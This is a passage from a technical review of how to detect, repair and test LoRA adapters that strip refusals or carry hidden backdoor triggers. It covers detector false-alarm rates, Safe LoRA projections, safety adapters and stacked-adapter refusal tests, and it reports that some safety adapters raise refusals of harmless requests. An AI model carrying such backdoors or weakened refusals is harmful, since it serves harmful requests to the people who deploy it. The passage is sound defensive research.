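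Across the 24 healthy and preference-trained adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the adapters identically and 0 would mean no relation. Most of the correlation comes from the difference between the two groups. Healthy adapters scored around 0.001 and preference-trained ones around 0.999, including those with reversed helpfulness, which raised harmful compliance by only 4.1 points. A high score therefore showed that an adapter was preference-trained, but not how unsafe it was.

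The classifier may also have learned to recognize the training method rather than harm, because all the healthy adapters came from ordinary training on good answers and all the altered ones in this comparison came from preference training. An adapter trained to prefer good answers over bad ones would have shown whether it had, but Paul did not make one.

Within the group with reversed harmlessness, longer training produced both larger weight changes and more harmful compliance, with a rank correlation of about 0.99 between the two. This doesn't show that larger adapters are generally more dangerous, because these adapters were all trained with the same recipe, and Lee and colleagues built a harmful adapter with a much smaller weight change than an ordinary one.

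Paul deliberately altered every harmful adapter and says that drift from ordinary training is untested and probably harder to detect. If the base model is known, a more direct check for such drift is to load the adapter and measure how often the model answers harmful requests. This needs no examples of bad adapters and no trained detector.

### Why perfect scores may not hold on a hub

In the laboratory, researchers make both the clean and the bad adapters, usually with the same software and settings, so the intended difference stands out. Adapters on a hub also differ in rank, training method, dataset and the parts of the model they change. A detector can wrongly flag any of these differences as a backdoor, or miss a backdoor among them. The defective adapters that Aharon and colleagues found would add variety that no detector has been trained on.

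Some detectors also check only part of what a typical hub adapter changes. The two attention-based detectors would skip the feed-forward matrices, which most of the community adapters collected by Liu and colleagues also change. In Lelle's adapters, the backdoor was mostly in those matrices. When Lelle replaced the output of one feed-forward matrix in four neighboring layers with that of a clean adapter, the rate of the hidden behavior fell from 73% to 3% in the best case. The same replacement for one of the attention matrices never brought the rate below 47%.

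Even a detector that kept its accuracy would run into a problem of numbers. Hugging Face already had more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024, according to Sun and colleagues. Suppose a hub has 10,000 adapters and 10 are bad. A detector that catches 99% of bad adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would give

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alerts

9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 false alerts

Only 9% of the alerts (9.9 of about 110) would be correct. That percentage depends heavily on how many adapters are bad and on the false alarm rate. In every case in this table, the detector catches 99% of bad adapters.

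| Bad adapters among 10,000 | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 9.9 | 599 | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |

The last row resembles a laboratory test in which half the adapters have a backdoor. The first row uses a false-alarm rate of 6%, which a test with no false alarms on 50 clean adapters cannot rule out. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need to test about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. Nobody knows how many adapters on real hubs have backdoors, so it is unclear which row applies to them.

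The detector is still useful even though only 9% of the adapters it flags are bad, because it narrows 10,000 adapters to 110, which a hub could then examine by slower means. A user who can easily find a substitute might reasonably skip any flagged adapter, since its chance of being bad has risen from 0.1% to 9%. But a hub that deleted every flagged adapter would remove ten harmless ones for each bad one.

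Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, avoid this choice by screening prompts instead of rejecting whole adapters. Before deployment, LoRAScan runs ordinary prompts through the adapter and picks the 5% of its matrix pairs whose activations vary least. During use, it measures how strongly each new prompt activates the A matrices in those pairs and whether the activity is concentrated on a few words. It refuses prompts with unusually high scores and passes the rest to the unchanged model. Setup requires no examples of backdoors.

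In tests on 75 backdoored adapters across five chat models, the method reportedly rejected 98.49% of prompts containing a trigger, with a small error rate on clean ones. A false alarm blocks one answer rather than the whole adapter, though a 1% false alarm rate would still block one in every hundred ordinary requests. The method works only if prompts with a trigger stand out from ordinary ones, so it probably wouldn't help with an adapter that weakens refusals without a trigger.

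## Repairing adapters and testing the assembled model

When a detector flags an adapter, a user can discard it, but many users would rather keep the skill and remove the harm. Someone who trains an adapter can choose a method that disturbs refusals less, but someone who downloads a finished one can only alter its weights, add another adapter to the stack or test the assembled model.

### Training that leaves refusals alone

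In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe GuardSpace, a training method meant to make an adapter inactive on harmful prompts. Before training, they run several hundred harmful prompts through the base model, record the inputs to each layer, and use these to calculate a matrix P that removes every direction the recorded inputs span. The adapter then acts on Px instead of the layer's input x. If all the recorded inputs lay along (1, 0), P would turn the harmful input (3, 0) into (0, 0) and an ordinary input (3, 2) into (0, 2). Whatever the adapter learns in training, it adds nothing to the layer's output for a recorded harmful input.

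The GuardSpace experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat, trained on GSM8K math problems with 10% harmful examples mixed in. Ordinary LoRA training raised the share of unsafe answers from 2.4% to 56.0%, while GuardSpace kept it at 3.6%. Math accuracy was also higher with GuardSpace, at 28.0% against 23.8%. When the training data was clean, the unsafe share rose to 8.8% with ordinary LoRA and 2.8% with GuardSpace. With the harmful examples included, removing P from GuardSpace left the unsafe share at 52.0%, so P provided nearly all the protection. GuardSpace's unsafe share was 24.8% with 120 recorded prompts and settled between 4% and 6% with more than 220.

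GuardSpace has a complication for anyone who publishes adapters. It doesn't start B at zero, as ordinary LoRA does. It starts A and B from the parts of the base weights that matter least on harmful prompts, and it subtracts their contribution from the frozen weights so that the layer's output is unchanged when training begins. An author who uploaded only the trained matrices would be publishing an adapter that doesn't fit the ordinary base model. Expressed as a change to the original weights, the adapter is

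ΔW = (B₁A₁ − B₀A₀)P

where B₀ and A₀ are the starting matrices and B₁ and A₁ the trained ones. Its rank can be twice that of either product, so the rank of 128 used in the experiments could give an adapter of rank 256.

The protection also depends on the adapter being used alone. For a recorded prompt, a GuardSpace adapter changes nothing in the first layer, so the second layer receives the same input as in the base model, and the same holds for each later layer. If another adapter in the stack changes the output of a lower layer, a higher layer receives x + e instead of x. The GuardSpace adapter then adds (B₁A₁ − B₀A₀)Pe, which may not be zero. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested only one adapter at a time.

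GuardSpace is compared with earlier methods, including SaLoRA, which projects what the adapter adds to the activations onto directions perpendicular to the model's original safety features.

Asif and Amiri's RefusalGuard discourages harmful changes without blocking them. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = average of ‖P_ref(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is an activation before the method edits it, h′ is the activation afterwards, and P_ref keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the original model's refusal directions. Edits in other directions add no penalty, so the model can still learn the task. The average covers only ordinary training examples, so the penalty doesn't measure how the edits affect harmful prompts. RefusalGuard produces edits to activations rather than a weight change, so a user can't add its result to a stack with the usual formula.

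These methods help honest authors who know about them. A downloader can't apply them afterwards, and usually can't tell whether an author did.

### Safe LoRA, step by step

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, describe a repair that works on a finished adapter and needs no training data. It compares the adapter with the change that turned the pretrained model into one that refuses. For each weight matrix the adapter alters, the procedure has four steps:

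1. Subtract the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. The columns of V span the safety subspace.
2. Project the adapter's change onto that subspace: ΔW′ = CΔW, where C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.
3. Calculate the similarity between the original and projected changes, ⟨ΔW, ΔW′⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖ΔW′‖), where ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.
4. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with ΔW′. Otherwise leave it alone.

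Suppose the safety direction in two dimensions is (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and the adapter's change is (1, 0). The change's component along the safety direction is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so its projection is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), which has length 0.6. The cosine similarity between the change and its projection is 0.36 / (1 × 0.6) = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, Safe LoRA replaces (1, 0) with (0.36, 0.48), and with a threshold of 0.5, it keeps (1, 0).

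The projection discards (0.64, −0.48), the part perpendicular to the safety direction, along with any skill stored there. The threshold therefore determines how much skill the user risks losing. A repaired change is still a small adapter, because C multiplies from the left and C(BA) = (CB)A.

Safe LoRA needs both an aligned and an unaligned checkpoint. Developers often publish a pretrained and an instruction-trained version, and Hsu and colleagues use those by default. The results were extremely close when they instead made the unaligned model by fine-tuning the chat model on harmful examples, which a user would have to do if the base model had no published pretrained version. V also contains everything else the model learned in chat training, such as following instructions, so the "safety" subspace isn't only about safety.

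The exact projection took 2.17 seconds per matrix on a powerful graphics card, so the researchers mostly used a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which took under a hundredth of a second. It gave slightly better results, but it isn't a true projection. The two formulas agree in the example above because V has length one. If V were (0.06, 0.08) instead, the exact formula would still give (0.36, 0.48), while the fast one would give (0.036, 0.048), a tenth of that. Some of the benefit may therefore come from shrinking the adapter in the repaired layers, much as lowering its weight would.

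### Safe LoRA's results and what it costs

The table shows the original results. Hsu and colleagues counted an answer as harmful compliance if it contained no refusal phrase.

| Model and training data | Before training | Ordinary LoRA | After Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, 100 harmful examples | 3.0% | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% |
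| Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 3.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 100 harmful examples | 7.3% | 94.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 6.4% | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| Gemma, dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.1% | 93.3% | 32.4% |

The rows with only harmful examples are the least informative, because deleting the adapter would have had about the same effect as repairing it. The researchers projected every layer, and the repaired models scored almost the same as the originals on refusals and general quality.

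The dialogue summaries are a better test because the adapters had improved them, so the repair could undo that improvement. On Llama 2, a score for how well the summaries matched reference versions rose from 34% to 50.7% with ordinary LoRA, and it was 49.8% after the repair. The repair needed to project only seven of the 64 matrices on Llama 2, but about 35% of them on Llama 3. Gemma's score fell more, from 50.0% to 46.5%, and the model still complied with almost a third of the harmful requests after the repair.

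In another test on Llama 2, the researchers projected seven matrices when 10% of the data was harmful, 18 when it was 30%, and 34 when it was 50%. They knew those percentages because they had mixed the data themselves, but a downloader wouldn't know them and would have to choose a threshold by testing the repaired model.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA again in June 2026 on the same four models and verifiable tasks as in their study of harmless training. From all their training settings, they picked the most accurate ordinary adapter, the most accurate repaired one and the safest repaired one. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 labeled unsafe.

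| Model and task | No adapter | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Science10k | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Science10k | 26.1% / 9.4% | 55.4% / 10.8% | 47.4% / 8.3% | 46.3% / 6.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B, GSM8K | 57.7% / 27.0% | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
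| Qwen 3 8B, Science10k | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

The trade-off between accuracy and safety is clearest in the first row. The most accurate repaired adapter lost less than a point of accuracy and halved the share of unsafe responses, but the safest one kept only about a sixth of the accuracy gained from training. On Qwen 3 8B with Science10k, both repaired versions were less accurate and less safe than the ordinary adapter.

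Across 16 combinations of model and task, the most accurate repaired adapter was less accurate than the ordinary one in 11, equally accurate in one and more accurate in four. It gave fewer unsafe answers than the ordinary adapter in 11 combinations and more in five, though one of the 11 reductions was only 0.02 points. There was often not much to repair, because ordinary training on these tasks did little lasting damage to most of the models.

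Two other groups found that Safe LoRA recovered less safety than in the original experiments. Zhang, Yang and colleagues mixed 10% harmful data into GSM8K and found that Safe LoRA cut the share of unsafe answers from 56.0% to 36.0% on Llama 2. *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 75.2% to 26.6% on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Both groups were comparing Safe LoRA with their own methods, so they had less reason to look for its best settings.

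### Repairing a stack

Safe LoRA's threshold test can give the wrong answer if a user applies it to each adapter separately. For example, with the safety direction still (0.6, 0.8), one adapter's change might be (1, 0.5) and another's (−0.2, −1.1). Each has a similarity of 0.89 with its projection onto the safety direction, so Safe LoRA would leave both unchanged even at a threshold of 0.7. But their sum, (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to the safety direction, so projection would remove all of it.

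The second adapter also points against the safety direction, yet it scores 0.89 because similarity measures only how close a change lies to the line through that direction, not which way it points along the line. Repairing the summed change avoids the first problem but not this one. Hsu and colleagues repaired only single adapters and models, and they warn that an attacker who knows the method might find a way around it.

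Another approach is to change the rule that combines the adapters. AlignMerge, from Roy and colleagues, and LED-Merging both do this. AlignMerge was tested on merges that included a safety-tuned model. A stack of downloaded adapters usually has no safety-tuned member, because its refusal training is in the base model, but a user can add one.

### Adding a safety adapter to the stack

A safety adapter is a LoRA adapter trained to make the base model refuse harmful requests more reliably. The simplest way to use one is to add it like any other adapter, but it can then interfere with the skills the user wants, or those skills can interfere with it.

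Ham and colleagues try to prevent this by removing the part of the safety adapter that overlaps with the user's adapter. They calculate a set of perpendicular unit directions, Q, that spans the columns of the user adapter's B matrix, using a standard procedure called QR decomposition. The merged model is then

W = W₀ + ½(ΔW_user + (I − αQQᵀ)ΔW_safety)

where I is the identity matrix and α sets how much of the overlap to remove. Suppose the user adapter can only change outputs along (1, 0) and the safety adapter's change is (0.6, 0.8). With α = 1 the safety adapter becomes (0, 0.8), and with α = 0.5 it becomes (0.3, 0.8). The ½ in front halves both adapters, so the user's adapter runs at half strength.

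The full method also changes how the user's adapter is trained. During training, the researchers attach a frozen "buffer" adapter that already makes the model comply with harmful requests, and they remove it afterwards. Because the model already complies, the user's adapter learns less harmful behavior from the harmful examples in the user's data. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on GSM8K with 10% harmful examples.

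| Training of the user's adapter | Safety adapter | Unsafe answers | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary | Merged as it is | 9.6% | 67.3% |
| Ordinary | Merged without the overlap | 21.8% | 56.6% |
| With buffer | None | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| With buffer | Merged as it is | 4.7% | 74.0% |
| With buffer | Merged without the overlap | 8.4% | 77.5% |

The researchers recommend the setup in the last row, where the unsafe share stayed between 8% and 9% whether none or all of the user's data was harmful. But the second and third rows apply to someone who downloads an adapter, because its author almost certainly trained it without a buffer. In those rows, the special merge did worse than the plain one on both measures. Ham and colleagues explain that an ordinary adapter has already stored the harmful changes in its own directions, and the special merge protects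 those directions from the safety adapter.

On this evidence, the plain merge is the better choice for a downloader. It cut unsafe answers from 75.2% to 9.6% and lowered math accuracy by about one point, although this result comes from one model, one task and one kind of harmful data. The buffer adapter is also dangerous by itself, and the researchers say that whoever runs the training service should control it tightly.

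A safety adapter doesn't necessarily protect refusals from another adapter in the same stack. In the appendix to *Safe LoRA*, Hsu and colleagues trained a first adapter with Vaccine, an earlier method meant to harden models against harmful training, then trained a second on dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The model's harmful compliance rate was 94.9% with both adapters, compared with 45.5% for the ordinary adapter alone.

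### A safety adapter that switches on when needed

*CLEAR* (2026) describes a safety adapter whose strength depends on the prompt. A small network, the gate, computes a number g between 0 and 1 from the base model's activations in three layers. Each adapted layer then computes W₀x + gΔWx. When a prompt looks harmless, g is near zero and the model is almost unmodified, while a prompt that looks harmful produces a g high enough to apply most of the safety adapter. The gate computes g once, before the model starts to write and with the safety adapter switched off, and the value stays the same for the whole answer.

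The table compares this with the same kind of adapter left on all the time. The figures are medians of three runs.

| Model | Safety adapter | Harmful compliance (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Gated | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% |
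| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | None | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | Always on | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | Gated | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% |

The gate preserved most of the math accuracy on Llama but prevented only about 40% of the loss on Gemma, where it also doubled refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the method cut harmful compliance from 29.0% to 2.0% with no loss of accuracy on GSM8K, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.0% to 6.4%.

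The starting rate of 32.3% for Llama is surprisingly high, since Ding measured 5.6% for the same model on HarmBench with HarmBench's own classifier. The two experiments may have used different parts of HarmBench or different settings. The rate did drop to 0.5% in this experiment, but a user whose model starts near 5% has much less to gain.

Neither Ham and colleagues nor *CLEAR* tested a safety adapter in a stack of unknown adapters. The gate may be unreliable in such a stack because it was trained on the activations of the unmodified base model, which other adapters shift. The fixed cutoff of Lee and colleagues' probe was often in the wrong place on damaged models. A gate with a similar fault would give a harmful prompt a low g and leave the safety adapter almost off just when the stack had weakened the model's own refusals.

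A user could avoid this by switching off every adapter while the gate processes the prompt, since the software already makes a separate pass for the gate. The gate would then receive the activations it was trained on. Even then, only a test of the whole stack would show whether the safety adapter still restores refusals in a model that other adapters have changed.

### Testing the stack

A stack check is a refusal test run with all the chosen adapters loaded, so it can catch interactions that per-adapter checks miss. A reasonable version has five steps:

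1. Write down the exact setup: the base model and its revision, each adapter file and its hash, the weights, the merging method and the system prompt.
2. Send a fixed list of harmful requests to the base model with no adapters and save the answers. Do the same with a list of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
3. Load the whole stack and send exactly the same requests at the same settings.
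4. Score both sets of answers with the same judge, preferably two different ones, and read a sample.
5. Check that the answers are coherent.

The harmless requests matter most for a stack with a safety adapter in it, which may refuse too much.

The coherence step is needed because safety judges can make errors on garbled or one-letter answers. If perplexity is much higher with the stacked adapters than without them, the safety score means little until someone has read the answers. For an adapter that makes the model reply in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the harmful requests in that format.

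Because request lists can disagree about the same adapter, a user should draw on more than one and include borderline requests.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the stack refuses or safely answers every request on the list. If the true harmful compliance rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

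p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Requests with no harmful answer | Rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A clean result on 300 requests therefore puts the rate below about 1%, but only for the kinds of requests on the list. If all 300 are in plain English, the result doesn't measure how the model handles jailbreak prompts or other languages. The requests must also be independent. Ten rewordings each of 30 requests are closer to 30 tests than to 300.

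The base model itself often complies with some of the harmful requests, so the user has to decide whether the stack is worse. Sending the same requests to both makes this easier. Suppose the base model complies with 15 of 300 requests and the stack with 27, with 14 requests changing from refusal to compliance and two changing the other way. If the stack made no real difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely. The chance that at least 14 of the 16 changes would be from refusal to compliance is about 0.2%, so the user can be fairly sure that the stack is worse.

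Running each adapter alone on the same list shows where the harm comes from. With two adapters, that makes four setups and 1,200 answers, which is still a small job. If one adapter causes most of the increase, the user can drop it. If both look fine alone but the stack doesn't, lowering the adapters' weights may help, though the new setup needs its own check.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the setup that was tested. Adding or updating an adapter, changing the weight given to an adapter, switching the merging method or revising the base model calls for a new test.

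Removing an adapter also calls for a test of the assembled model. In Ding's control test, the benign coding adapter caused harmful compliance, and the colluding math adapter reduced it. A user who unloaded the math adapter, perhaps after reading that it was malicious, would have had a less safe model.

Even a new safety check won't reveal a backdoor if none of the test requests contains its trigger. A user who needs more protection can run a separate guard model that reads each prompt and answer. The guard has its own weights, so adapters loaded onto the base model can't alter it. However, running it takes a lot of extra memory and compute for a small setup. Llama Guard 3 has eight billion weights, as many as the Llama models in most of these experiments. In a live system, it would also make the same mistakes it makes as a judge.
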